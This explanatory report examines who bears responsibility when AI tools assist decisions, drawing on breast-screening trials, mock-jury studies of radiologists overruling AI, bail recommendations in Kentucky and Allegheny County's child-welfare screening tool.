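| Design | Who read the scan | Who else might have caught it | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading | Two radiologists | The consensus conference, if either reader had flagged it | Two named readers |
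| Sorting, with an AI score of 6 | One radiologist | A second radiologist, if the score had been 10 | One named reader and a low score |
| AI in place of a reader, which also finds nothing | One radiologist and the AI | The radiologist whom the AI replaced | One named reader and a negative AI result |
| Prompt that a radiologist rejects | Two radiologists and the AI | The consensus conference, if she had accepted the prompt | Two named readers and a rejected warning |

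In all four designs, the screening programme owes the woman an explanation, since it invited her and sent her the result. The designs differ in who can supply that explanation. Whether anyone owes her compensation depends on national law.

Under ordinary double reading, an inquiry into a missed tumour can question two readers. Each saw all the images, and either could have sent the case to the consensus conference without the other's agreement. Neither had a warning. That both missed the tumour suggests it was hard to see, although in Skåne the first reader's judgement may have influenced the second's.

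Under sorting, the only named reader can explain why she saw nothing suspicious, but not why nobody else looked, because she didn't decide that a score of 6 gets one reader. The research team sets that threshold in a trial, and the programme's managers and advisers set it in routine use. If a second radiologist would have spotted the tumour, the sorting rule caused this miss as much as the reader did. Under ordinary double reading, a second named person would also have had to overlook the tumour. Sorting removes that person and shifts part of her responsibility to the people who set the threshold, who never saw the scan.

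The reader's task also becomes harder in one respect, because cancers are so rare among low-scoring scans. Among the first 40,000 women in MASAI's AI group, radiologists found six cancers in 30,464 scans with scores of 1 to 7, about one in 5,000. Most of the trial's radiologists read more than 5,000 scans a year, so someone who read only these low-scoring ones would find roughly one cancer a year. As with Uber's operators, this rarity makes a miss more likely. MASAI's readers also knew from the low score that cancer was unlikely, and the designers hoped this would make them slower to flag a scan as suspicious.

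This does not mean that the people who set the threshold deserve blame. They have a strong justification, since the arrangement as a whole found 76 more cancers with 48,444 fewer readings. They are still accountable for the miss, but they may never be asked to explain it, because the only name on the reading is the radiologist's. Lång and colleagues argue that leaving the final decision on recall to a radiologist is a practical way to meet "established medicolegal requirements". It does ensure that someone can be questioned. If the radiologist must also answer for the lack of a second reading, she starts to resemble Elish's moral crumple zone. The resemblance is only partial, because she saw the whole scan and could have referred it to a consensus meeting, and it would be fair to blame her for overlooking an obvious tumour.

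The number of misses that sorting causes is hard to estimate, because nobody carried out the second readings that might have prevented them. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of Norwegian screening data, found that the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave the top score to 45% of interval cancers. More than half would have gone to a single reader under MASAI's rule. But the Norwegian programme had already missed these cancers, so an additional reader might not have caught most of them.

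When AI replaces one of the readers, it cannot answer questions about its reading. The remaining radiologist can defend her own judgement, but questions about the AI's go to its manufacturer, which should know what kinds of tumour the software tends to miss, and to the screening programme that bought it. They might have to explain a result like the one in MASAI, where the AI group had more cancers detected overall but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 against 40), a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram. That difference may well be due to chance. If later studies confirmed it, a programme that had kept using the software without an extra safeguard would bear much more responsibility than the radiologist reading alongside it.

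This changes if the AI flags the tumour and the consensus conference dismisses it. Several radiologists have then looked at the suspicious area and made the decisive judgement. The first reader's oversight did no harm by itself, because the case still reached the conference.

The prompt has almost the opposite effect to sorting. It gives the radiologist a second chance and shows her where to look, which improves both her control and her knowledge. A radiologist who rejects the prompt can no longer say that nothing drew her attention to the area if the woman turns out to have cancer. PRAIM could count the prompts that radiologists saw and accepted only because the system logged them. A hospital that stores the same information for individual patients will have evidence that a named reader received a warning and dismissed it.

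That evidence can mislead without context. It shows that a radiologist rejected a warning about a tumour, but not how many harmless areas she correctly dismissed that month, and it may not include her reason for rejecting the warning. Researchers have run mock trials with jurors to examine how much a dismissed AI finding counts against a radiologist.

The warning may also reach only one of the two readers. Of the 260,739 women in PRAIM's AI group, 152,970 had just one radiologist who used the AI viewer, and the other radiologist did not see the AI's assessment. Both could miss the same tumour, but only one would have a rejected prompt on file. In the comparison group, neither reader used the viewer, but the software still calculated its predictions in the background. It rated 3,140 of these women's scans suspicious enough for the safety net. Radiologists may well have flagged many of them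 unprompted. Where they didn't, nobody saw the warning, so it would be wrong to treat it as evidence against the readers.

In PRAIM, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on those without a tag or a prompt. They found 20 cancers among the 154,891 tagged scans in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if radiologists had not read the tagged scans at all, they would have had 57% fewer scans to read, and the programme would still have found about 17% more cancers than it did without AI. But the women with those 20 cancers would have received normal results without any radiologist seeing their scans, and only the people who approved leaving the scans unread would have been left to explain the missed cancers.

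### What professional bodies and programmes say

The European Society of Breast Imaging leaves the decision with the radiologist. Its recommendations, which Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) set out in *ESR Essentials*, describe AI as an optional aid. Radiologists may accept or overrule its findings, taking all the clinical information into account, and need not explain their choice in their report. The society's reason is that nobody has shown that AI improves patients' long-term outcomes. The MASAI trial's interval-cancer results, published five months later, do not settle that question because the trial has not yet shown whether AI leads to fewer advanced cancers in later screening rounds.

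Letting radiologists overrule the software without giving reasons saves time and signals that disagreement is a normal part of the job. But it may protect them less well when a system stores its own findings. Parikh and Lexa (2026), in *Radiologist burnout*, report that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently in the image archive and that some radiologists now write down why they disagree with a false alarm. A short note could help a radiologist defend a reasonable decision years later, but Parikh and Lexa warn that writing these notes slows radiologists down and can add to resentment and burnout. A programme could limit the burden by asking for a reason only when a radiologist rejects a prompt, which in PRAIM happened on fewer than one in 200 scans in the AI group.

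Radiologists disagree about liability. Parikh and Lexa cite a survey of 675 members of the European Society of Radiology, in which 41% expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility if an AI system contributed to a bad outcome, and another 41% favoured sharing it between the radiologist and the manufacturer. Neither answer assigns responsibility to the screening programme that decides which scans get one reader.

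The breast imaging society's rule on overruling AI does not help with that decision either, because a radiologist who reads a low-scoring scan alone has no AI finding to overrule. The society says AI could at least partly replace one of the two readers, provided programmes monitor outcomes such as recall, biopsy and cancer detection rates. Eisemann and colleagues want guidelines or a similar authority to define when AI may replace human double reading, once the risks, benefits and legal implications have been assessed.

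The UK National Screening Committee advises ministers and the NHS on screening and has announced new guidance on how programmes could use AI. It is responsible for recommending major changes to screening programmes, according to the since-withdrawn *Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2021). If the committee recommended a sorting rule, patients would at least know which public body to ask for the reasons.

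To answer these questions well, a programme would have to review its interval cancers and record the AI score and number of readers for each, because overall detection rates can rise even while the sorting rule causes some new misses. MASAI's lead investigator, Kristina Lång, says in Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that her team is checking which of the trial's interval cancers were visible in retrospect. The team is also running the AI on the scans from the double-reading group, which could show how many of the cancers found there the AI would have sent to a single reader.

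## Mock trials of radiologists who disagreed with AI

A patient who sues over a missed tumour or brain bleed may discover that the hospital's AI had flagged it. The radiologist then has to explain why she overruled a correct warning. In the United States, a jury usually decides such a case if it reaches trial, so researchers have asked members of the public to read short invented cases and judge the doctor as jurors would. Participants judged a radiologist much more harshly when the AI had flagged the bleed she missed, but less so if she had first read the scan on her own.

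### One missed bleed in five versions

Michael Bernstein, an experimental psychologist at Brown University, and colleagues published the first of their two experiments in *NEJM AI* in May 2025. The 1,334 participants were US adults whose primary language was English, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. In the experiment, 652 participants read about a missed brain bleed and 682 about a missed cancer.

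In the bleed case, a patient arrives at an emergency department with stroke symptoms. A clot or a bleed could be the cause, and doctors need to know which because the drug t-PA dissolves clots but can make a bleed much worse. The radiologist sees no bleeding on the CT scan. The patient receives t-PA and suffers irreversible brain damage. In the cancer case, the radiologist misses an abnormality in the patient's chest, treatment starts late, and the patient dies.

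Each participant read one of five versions, which differed only in the information about AI, as Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* explains. The results for the bleed were as follows:

| Information about AI | Participants who found the radiologist liable |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56.3% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About a third |
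| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |
| The AI found it, and participants learned that half of its alarms are false | 48.8% |

The share of mock jurors who held the radiologist liable was almost 17 percentage points higher when the AI had correctly flagged the bleed than when no AI was used, although her mistake and the patient's injury were the same. With roughly 130 people per version, sampling error means the true difference could be anywhere between about 5 and 28 points. When the AI also missed the bleed and jurors weren't told its error rate, the share was only 6 points lower than without AI, which could easily be chance.

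Telling participants about the false alarms eliminated the penalty in the bleed case. In the cancer case, disclosing error rates had no statistically significant effect. A lawyer defending a radiologist therefore can't count on these figures to persuade a jury. The experiment does not explain why disclosure reduced the penalty in one case and not clearly in the other.

Jurors can reasonably blame a radiologist somewhat more for ignoring a correct alarm, because the alarm gave the radiologist a reason to look again. But jurors may also trust the alarm too much. Bernstein suspects that people assume AI "is magic and gets everything perfect".

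Jurors were hard on radiologists long before AI. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone has pointed out an abnormality and lay jurors can see it for themselves, it is difficult to persuade them to excuse a trained specialist who missed it. This is a form of hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was easier to foresee than it was. An AI mark may strengthen this bias because the program flagged the bleed on the day, before the outcome was known, whereas an expert witness points to it years later, already knowing it is there. The mark makes the bleed seem to have been easy to see, even if the program detected a pattern that few radiologists could have.

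### What an error rate tells a jury

The false discovery rate, the share of an AI's alarms that are false, was the figure that helped the radiologist most in the bleed case. A rate of 50% means that half of the flagged patients really are bleeding, so an alarm gives the radiologist a very strong reason to look again. Participants may instead have taken it to mean that the AI was no better than a coin toss.

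As an invented example, suppose the AI flags 200 scans, and 100 of them contain a bleed. A good radiologist misses only ten of the bleeds and correctly clears 95 of the 100 scans without one. Of the 105 flagged scans she clears, ten, or almost one in ten, contain a bleed. If the patient is about to receive a drug as dangerous as t-PA, she should probably ask a colleague to look at the scan before overruling the AI.

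The same example also shows why jurors should hear the rate. The radiologist correctly dismissed 95 false alarms, and those patients might otherwise have gone without a drug they needed. Jurors who hear only about the harmed patient can't see that dismissing alarms is a necessary part of her work.

The other figure, the false omission rate, is the share of the AI's all-clears that are wrong. It can mislead jurors in the radiologist's favour. If the rate is low and the AI missed the bleed, jurors may conclude that the bleed was very hard to see. But the rate also depends on how common bleeds are. If only one scan in 1,000 contained a bleed, a program that labelled every scan normal would have a false omission rate of 0.1%. A jury would learn more from the program's sensitivity, the share of actual bleeds it catches, preferably for bleeds of a similar size.

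### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result

Bernstein's group used the bleed case again in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (*Nature Health*, March 2026). The 282 participants each read one of two versions. This time, the AI correctly flagged the scan in both versions, and the radiologist concluded that there was no bleeding. In one version, she read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, she read it without AI, then saw the result and read it again.

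Among participants told that the radiologist did a single reading, 106 of 142 (74.7%) found that the radiologist had failed in her duty of care to the patient. Among those told that she did two readings, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes jurors as "almost 50% more likely" to side against the radiologist who read once, but the figure calculated from the study's results is 41%.

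The radiologist who read once fared about as badly as the one in the 2025 experiment whose AI had found the bleed (72.9%), and the radiologist who read twice fared about as well as the one in that experiment who had no AI (56.3%). The comparison is rough because the two experiments had different participants, but it suggests that the second reading removed most or all of the penalty for disagreeing with a correct AI.

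The experiment does not show which feature of the second workflow mattered. The radiologist read the scan twice, which may have seemed more diligent. She also formed a view before the AI could influence it, which may have made her final answer seem more considered. A hospital would need to know which feature mattered, because the software has to hide its result until she has committed to an initial reading if the order matters, whereas she could see the result first and then read the scan twice if only the number of readings matters. A third version with two readings after the AI's result would have separated the two explanations.

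Hiding the AI's result at first need not add much time. The safety net in the German screening study PRAIM works this way, and it covers only the roughly 1.5% of scans that the AI rates most suspicious. In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists knew each scan's risk score while reading it, which is closer to the version that jurors judged harshly. Radiologists found more cancers with AI in both studies, and neither study was designed to protect them from lawsuits, so the mock trials are a weak reason to prefer one design over the other, though a hospital could reasonably use them to choose between two otherwise equal designs.

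Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist who read the scan twice than toward the one who read it once, even though she had an additional chance to find the bleed and still missed it. Their leniency makes sense if they were judging her effort and independence rather than the result. For the patient, though, the first reading is useful only if it makes a correct final answer more likely, and the experiment kept the final answer wrong in both versions.

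### When the AI recommends a treatment

With treatment, there is often an accepted standard of care, and an AI may recommend departing from it for a particular patient. Legal scholars had warned that malpractice law would discourage doctors from taking such advice, because it tends to protect those who follow standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this in March 2020 on a nationally representative sample of US adults. The study excluded about a third of participants, nearly all for failing comprehension checks, which left 1,356.

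In their vignette, a doctor treats a woman with ovarian cancer at a hospital that routinely uses a program called Oncology-AI. The program recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or five times as much. The doctor either accepts the recommendation or gives the other dose, and the patient is harmed in every version. Participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. A higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

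Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with US and German adults in 2023 and with German physicians in 2023 and 2024. They included physicians because German courts, which do not use lay juries in these cases, routinely appoint an independent medical expert whose opinion often decides whether the care was adequate. The average ratings were:

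| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| High dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a misprint.)

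All four groups rated a doctor who accepted advice to give standard care as more reasonable than one who rejected it. When the AI recommended the high dose, accepting and rejecting received similar ratings. US adults slightly preferred acceptance in 2020, and none of the later groups showed a significant difference. Both papers call these ratings equivalent, but their test allowed a difference of up to half a standard deviation, or roughly 0.7 to 0.9 points on this scale. The studies could have missed a smaller preference, especially among the 248 physicians.

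A doctor who rejects advice to give the standard dose departs from both the AI's advice and standard care, so the low rating in that case reflects objections to both. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of the AI's advice. In 2020, doctors were rated 1.22 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose they gave than when it had recommended the other dose, whether they gave the standard dose or the high one. In the US sample from 2023, the difference was 0.42 points for either dose.

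American participants therefore gave the AI's recommendation about the same weight for both treatments, but only about a third as much in 2023 as in 2020. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to accept an AI's advice would grow as AI became more common. Two surveys with slightly different questions can't establish a trend, but these show no sign of that growth. Tacconelli and colleagues are right that the overall pattern held up, but it was weaker in 2023.

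Medical Protection, a not-for-profit organisation that protects healthcare professionals, warns that doctors may face negligence claims if they reject good AI advice and may become the "liability sink" if they follow bad advice (Phillips, 2026, *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*). In the experiments, rejecting good advice was the greater risk. Half of the participants found the radiologist liable when she and the AI both missed the bleed, compared with 72.9% when only the AI caught it. In the 2020 chemotherapy study, both doctors who followed the AI's harmful advice got better ratings than both doctors who rejected correct advice. A doctor who cared only about liability would usually do better by agreeing with the AI.

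### How much more cautious would a radiologist become?

This gives radiologists a reason for defensive deference, which means following the AI mainly because a wrong override would be harder to defend than a wrong acceptance. A radiologist who defers on a doubtful scan usually orders a follow-up, such as another scan. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, points out in the Penn State article that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of unnecessary tests, and everyone shares the expense.

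A simple model gives an idea of the size of the effect. Let *p* be the radiologist's estimate of the chance that an abnormality is present, *c* her loss from ordering a follow-up, and *L* her loss from a miss. If she weighs only these losses, ordering a follow-up is better for her when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, that is, when *p* is greater than *c*/*L*.

Suppose a miss is 25 times as bad for the radiologist as a follow-up (*L* = 25), so she orders a follow-up whenever her suspicion is above 1/25, or 4%. Suppose also that when the AI flags the scan, the harm to her from a miss rises in proportion to the share of mock jurors who would find her liable, which goes from 56.3% to 72.9%. That 29% increase raises *L* to about 32.4 and lowers her threshold to 1/32.4, or 3.1%. The threshold falls by about 23% whatever its original value, because it is multiplied by 56.3/72.9.

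Patients with a 3.1% to 4% chance of having an abnormality would now also get a follow-up. It would find nothing in about 96 or 97 out of 100 of them. Whether that is too many depends on how much a missed bleed harms the patient, which the model does not include. If radiologists had been ordering too few tests, the pressure to order more could help patients.

The threshold here is the level of suspicion at which the radiologist orders a follow-up. A credible alarm would also raise her suspicion, which is a good medical reason, unrelated to lawsuits, to order more follow-ups.

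The 23% rests on several assumptions:

- A follow-up always finds the abnormality and prevents the lawsuit, and its cost to the radiologist does not change when the AI raises an alarm.
- Liability accounts for the whole cost of a miss to her. If half of that cost were instead distress about the patient, which the AI's alarm would not change, the threshold would fall by about 13%.
- A missed abnormality is equally likely to lead to a lawsuit whether or not the AI flagged it. In practice, a recorded alarm could encourage patients to sue, which would lower the threshold further.
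- The share of individual participants who find her liable is a good stand-in for her chance of losing. If a jury of twelve simply followed any majority of seven or more, her chance of losing would rise from 56% to 92%, and the threshold would fall by about 39%.

The groups also had only about 130 people each. Allowing for sampling error, the fall could be anywhere from roughly 7% to 36%, so its direction is more certain than its size.

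Changing the workflow could reverse the effect. In the 2026 experiment, the share of participants who found a breach of duty was 29% lower when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result, rather than only once. In the same model, this raises the threshold by 41%, so she could dismiss more weak alarms. Disclosing the false alarms in the bleed case would raise the threshold by about 49%, but she could not know in advance whether a court would let the jury hear the false-alarm figure.

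### Few real claims so far

Participants in the vignette studies read a page of text alone, while real jurors hear witnesses, see the scan and deliberate. At trial, each side would call an expert, and the patient's lawyer could challenge an AI error rate by asking whether it applied to the hospital's scanners and patients. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how competing experts would affect the result. All of these studies begin after the harm has occurred, so they cannot show how often following or rejecting AI would lead to harm. The German physicians came from four academic hospitals and may lack the specialist and courtroom experience of a court-appointed expert.

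Researchers rely on invented cases largely because there are so few real ones. Tacconelli and colleagues mention that there are not enough negligence cases involving medical AI. In England, NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the National Health Service, similarly described AI as "still relatively novel from a claims perspective" in guidance published in September 2026. According to the guidance, no court decision has yet clarified the standard of care for doctors using AI. NHS Resolution also asks hospitals to report possible claims early.

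NHS Resolution's statistics might not reveal a gradual increase in claims involving AI. When someone asked for the number of claims caused by technology, software or AI, it logged the request as *Equipment malfunction, Problems with Medical Records, or Lack of Facilities*, so AI may not have its own category. Coroners, who investigate unexplained deaths in England and Wales, could provide another early sign. In *When AI Comes To The Coroner's Court* (2026), the law firm Weightmans expects coroners to start raising concerns about AI in their reports, which implies that few if any have done so.

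Lawsuits over radiology AI may not remain scarce, since those over earlier imaging technologies took years to appear. Berlin found that in Cook County, Illinois, the first lawsuit over ultrasound came more than ten years after its introduction, the first over CT after eight years and the first over MRI after four. Harm can also take years to become apparent, as with a slow-growing tumour.

An English claim would differ from the mock trials because a judge would normally decide it, mainly by applying the test from the *Bolam* case. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) notes that this would still be the main test. Under *Bolam*, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would have accepted her decision, provided that this opinion stands up to logical scrutiny. Other radiologists' views would therefore matter a great deal,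 which makes the German physicians a better guide to an English case than the American jurors. The physicians were more lenient overall, with ratings about 0.67 points higher than those of US adults, but they too thought less of a doctor who rejected the AI's advice to give standard care.

Second, the hospital would probably pay. The law firm Clyde & Co expects NHS trusts that use AI to have a non-delegable duty of care, meaning that they cannot escape liability by handing part of the work to someone or something else. NHS Resolution, which covers the trusts' negligence claims, thinks patients are far more likely to sue the NHS body than the AI's developer. Medical Protection wants legal reform, partly because courts in England and Wales have not treated standalone software as a "product" under the law that makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. Its paper *"Widening gulf" between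 AI and the law* (2026) warns that clinicians could absorb all the legal responsibility. For a radiologist employed by the NHS, the trust bears most of the financial risk, but a claim can still damage her reputation and cause years of stress.

Very few of these disputes reach a courtroom. In England, NHS Resolution reports that 99.8% of clinical negligence cases did not go to trial in 2024–25, and most American malpractice cases also settle. Mock verdicts can still influence a settlement, because both sides bargain based on what they think a court would decide. The expectation of blame can also affect radiologists when no one has filed a claim. In a survey of Society of Breast Imaging members that Parikh and Lexa cite, over 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress, making it the third most common source.

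## Bail and child-welfare decisions under expected blame

Mock trials measure how people judge a doctor after something has gone wrong, but they do not show whether doctors, or anyone else, change their decisions beforehand to avoid that judgement. Some of the best evidence on this comes from Kentucky, where a 2011 law gave bail judges recommendations based on a risk score they already had. The judges became more lenient. Economist Alex Albright thinks a likely reason is that they could now partly blame the recommendation if a released defendant committed a crime.

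### How Kentucky's recommendation worked

After an arrest in Kentucky, a pretrial officer, who worked for the court, interviewed the defendant and phoned a judge within 24 hours. The judge heard about the defendant and the alleged offence and set bail in a few minutes. She could demand money before release or let the defendant go without paying. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) calls the second option lenient bail.

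The officer could also tell the judge the defendant's risk level, which came from a checklist for predicting whether the defendant would miss court or be arrested again. The checklist added points for factors such as earlier missed court dates and pending cases. A total of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The judge heard the level but not the points.

From 8 June 2011, the law recommended lenient bail for every defendant at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for the rest. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as brief as "flight risk".

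A risk score ranks defendants, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Kentucky's legislators set a much more lenient limit than judges had been applying. About 90% of cases qualified for a recommendation of lenient bail, whereas judges had previously granted it in only 32%. Matching existing practice would have required a cut-off of 4 points instead of 14.

### Separating the recommendation from the score

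Albright studied about 131,000 bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013, when the formula for the score stayed the same. The same law also told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so she left those offences out. Lenient decisions rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31% among low- and moderate-risk cases, with no similar rise among high-risk cases.

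She then looked at defendants close to the cut-off between scores of 13 and 14. After the law, those just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. Besides getting a different recommendation, those below were labelled "moderate" instead of "high", and fewer of them had a previous felony conviction. The differences in label and felony record existed before the law too, when the gap in lenient bail was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 percentage points, an increase of about 40% on a base of 16%.

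The law also made it compulsory to discuss the risk level, which had been optional, so some judges may have been reacting to a level they had never asked for before. Albright estimated how common this was from the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The label made a difference of 7.9 points there before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20%, she puts the effect of the recommendation itself at 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30–40%. An earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024), gave 50% for marginal cases, but in the current version that figure describes only the broader comparison, without the adjustment.

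These estimates are fairly rough because the data cover less than three months before the law, but a simpler check supports them. Some defendants faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no risk factors, so any judge could tell they were low risk and can hardly have learned anything from hearing the words "low risk". Lenient bail also became about 15 percentage points more common for these defendants, from a base of 66%.

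### Who takes the blame for a release

Albright's explanation starts from the fact that only one of a judge's two possible mistakes is visible. If she releases a defendant and he commits a crime, everyone can see that she was wrong, but if she requires cash bail and he stays in jail because he can't pay, nobody will ever know whether he would have behaved well.

In Albright's model, the judge compares the blame she can expect from each type of bail. For money bail, this is the chance that the defendant stays in jail multiplied by the criticism she expects for jailing him. For lenient bail, it is the chance that he misbehaves multiplied by the blame she expects for releasing him. As an invented example, suppose that half of the defendants who get money bail stay in jail, that jailing someone brings 1 unit of blame, and that a bad release brings 5. The expected blame from money bail is then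 0.5, so she prefers lenient bail whenever the chance of misconduct is below 0.5/5, or 10%. If a recommendation reduces the blame for a bad release from 5 to 4, her limit rises to 12.5%. Defendants whose chance of misconduct is between 10% and 12.5% now go home without paying, even though she has learned nothing new about them.

Kentucky's recommendation affected judges who already knew the risk level, which it should not have done if recommendations mattered only for the information they conveyed. This is Albright's main evidence for the blame explanation. But the court data don't measure blame, and other motives fit them too. A judge might follow the recommendation because she thinks the legislature is entitled to set bail policy, or because agreeing is slightly easier than giving a reason. In a summary published by the Minneapolis Fed, Albright says only that the results are consistent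 with recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions", which would cover these motives as well.

Some anecdotes support the blame explanation. Albright cites reporting that New York judges routinely said they released people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for his removal over the low bail given to a man who later committed a deadly crime, partly because the bail did not match the risk assessment. Officials evidently have some reason to consider how a decision will look next to a risk score.

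Many Kentucky judges overrode the recommendation and gave up whatever protection it offered. In cases where the law advised against demanding money, the share in which judges followed that advice rose 15 points from 31%, so they still demanded money in roughly half. The American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms of this kind in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations.

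### What the public says about blame

If judges follow recommendations in order to avoid blame, one would expect the public to blame them less when they do. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested this with preregistered survey experiments, publishing their predictions before analysing the results. Participants read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decided alone. In others, an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended either probation or prison. Participants rated how much they blamed the judge.

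The first study pooled two samples with about 2,800 people in total. Participants blamed the judge slightly more when she had followed the algorithm than when she had decided alone, by 9% of the scale's length. When she had overruled a correct warning from the algorithm, they blamed her 6% more than when she had decided alone, measured the same way. The two increases did not differ significantly, and advice from the probation officer produced much the same result. Participants also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but this did not reduce the blame they gave the judge. In a second study with 1,423 people, neither increase was statistically significant.

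In the second study, following the advice gave the judge no protection, possibly because many participants thought she should have relied more on her own judgement. Those participants blamed her more. Participants with the most general trust in experts blamed the judge about 33% more for overruling the algorithm than those with the least.

Mock jurors, by contrast, were clearly harsher on a radiologist who overruled a correct AI. Her mistake may have seemed less excusable because the bleed was there on the scan, whereas the judge had to predict what someone would do.

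### Why judges might act on blame that never comes

Albright and Ozer's group can both be right, because a judge makes her decision before she knows how people will react, and she may guess wrong. She may also care less about the average citizen's reaction than about that of a newspaper or a rival candidate. A single attack advertisement about a release that went against the risk score could worry her more than the mild opinions of many citizens. However, Ozer and colleagues found no effect on whether participants would vote for the judge, so a judge who feared the voters themselves may have been worrying too much.

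The two studies also differ in who made the recommendation. In the survey, it came from a computer program designed by scientists and criminal-justice experts, whereas in Kentucky the state legislature made it and the score only determined which defendants it applied to. Judges have a much better excuse when they follow a law than when they follow a computer program, because legislators can be asked to defend their rule. The Kentucky result is therefore weak evidence that an AI's advice would have the same effect without an official policy behind it.

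Expected and actual blame can also differ in the opposite direction. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) had 149 people at a German university solve puzzles and then choose whether to let their own answers determine another participant's pay or to delegate the task. Half could delegate to another person and half to an algorithm that performed equally well. The participant whose pay was at stake could then raise or cut the chooser's earnings by up to €4.

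When the result was bad, people who had relied on the algorithm received an average bonus of about €1.30, compared with €0.85 for people who had relied on themselves. Relying on another person barely raised the bonus. The algorithm's advantage was only just statistically significant, and the researchers did not directly test whether it was larger than the advantage of using a person. The participants making the choice did not seem to expect this advantage. About 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to a person, a difference that could easily be chance, and their choice depended mainly on how badly they thought they had done on the puzzles.

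Expectations may also vary by profession. In *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*, Kharko, Locher and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,006 British general practitioners in 2024. Only 2% thought that generative AI tools would reduce their risk of legal action.

### Managers who could avoid explaining themselves

*Managerial advice-taking* (Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch, 2023) tested how people at work respond when following advice lets them avoid blame, which a survey of the public can't show. In the experiment, 143 managers from German-speaking countries forecast next year's sales of walking frames after seeing a forecast from either a human marketing expert or an AI. The researchers had deliberately used an unsuitable method to produce the forecast the managers saw, so a manager who wanted to be accurate should have changed it.

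A manager whose final forecast was more than 10% off would have to write a justification for the board, which would also question whether the manager was fit for the job. For some of the managers there was a way out, since they would not have to write anything if they left the adviser's forecast unchanged. The average change they made to the forecast was as follows:

| Adviser | Justification required for any large error | No justification if the forecast was left unchanged |
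|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 5.05% | 2.76% |
| AI | 5.18% | 5.99% |

With a human expert, managers changed the bad forecast only about half as much when the rule excused them from blame as when it did not. With an AI, the same rule did not reduce the changes. Aschauer and colleagues suggest that the managers doubted whether their superiors would accept an AI as the party at fault. Managers who felt at ease interacting with the AI behaved somewhat more as if they were dealing with a person.

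The group with a human expert and a way out had only 23 managers, and the corresponding AI group had 33. The difference between the two advisers narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so another experiment might not find it. But it fits the Kentucky case, where judges who followed the recommendation could put some of the blame on legislators. People may want to share blame mainly with someone who can bear it.

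### The Allegheny hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. In August 2016 it gave its call screeners the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a program that scores each report from 1 to 20 based on county records, such as earlier child-welfare cases and time in jail. A higher score means a higher predicted chance that the county will remove a child from the home within two years. The screener decides whether to send an investigator, but for the highest scores an investigation was the default, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to skip it.

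Under this rule, a screener could accept a high score and proceed, but had to persuade a colleague before rejecting one. If the child later came to harm, the file would show that two people had set aside a high score. Staff would therefore probably go along with high scores even when they had doubts.

For a time, a software fault made the program miscalculate some of its inputs and show screeners scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared these scores with the correct ones. Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if departing from it required a supervisor's approval. They could also draw on the caller's allegation, which the score did not take into account.

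The study shows that staff did not follow the scores blindly, but it does not show that they caught most of the errors. It covers only the tool's first years, and the county introduced a revised model in late 2018. Later interviews with the county's call screeners, reported in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), found that organisational pressure was one influence on how much they relied on the score.

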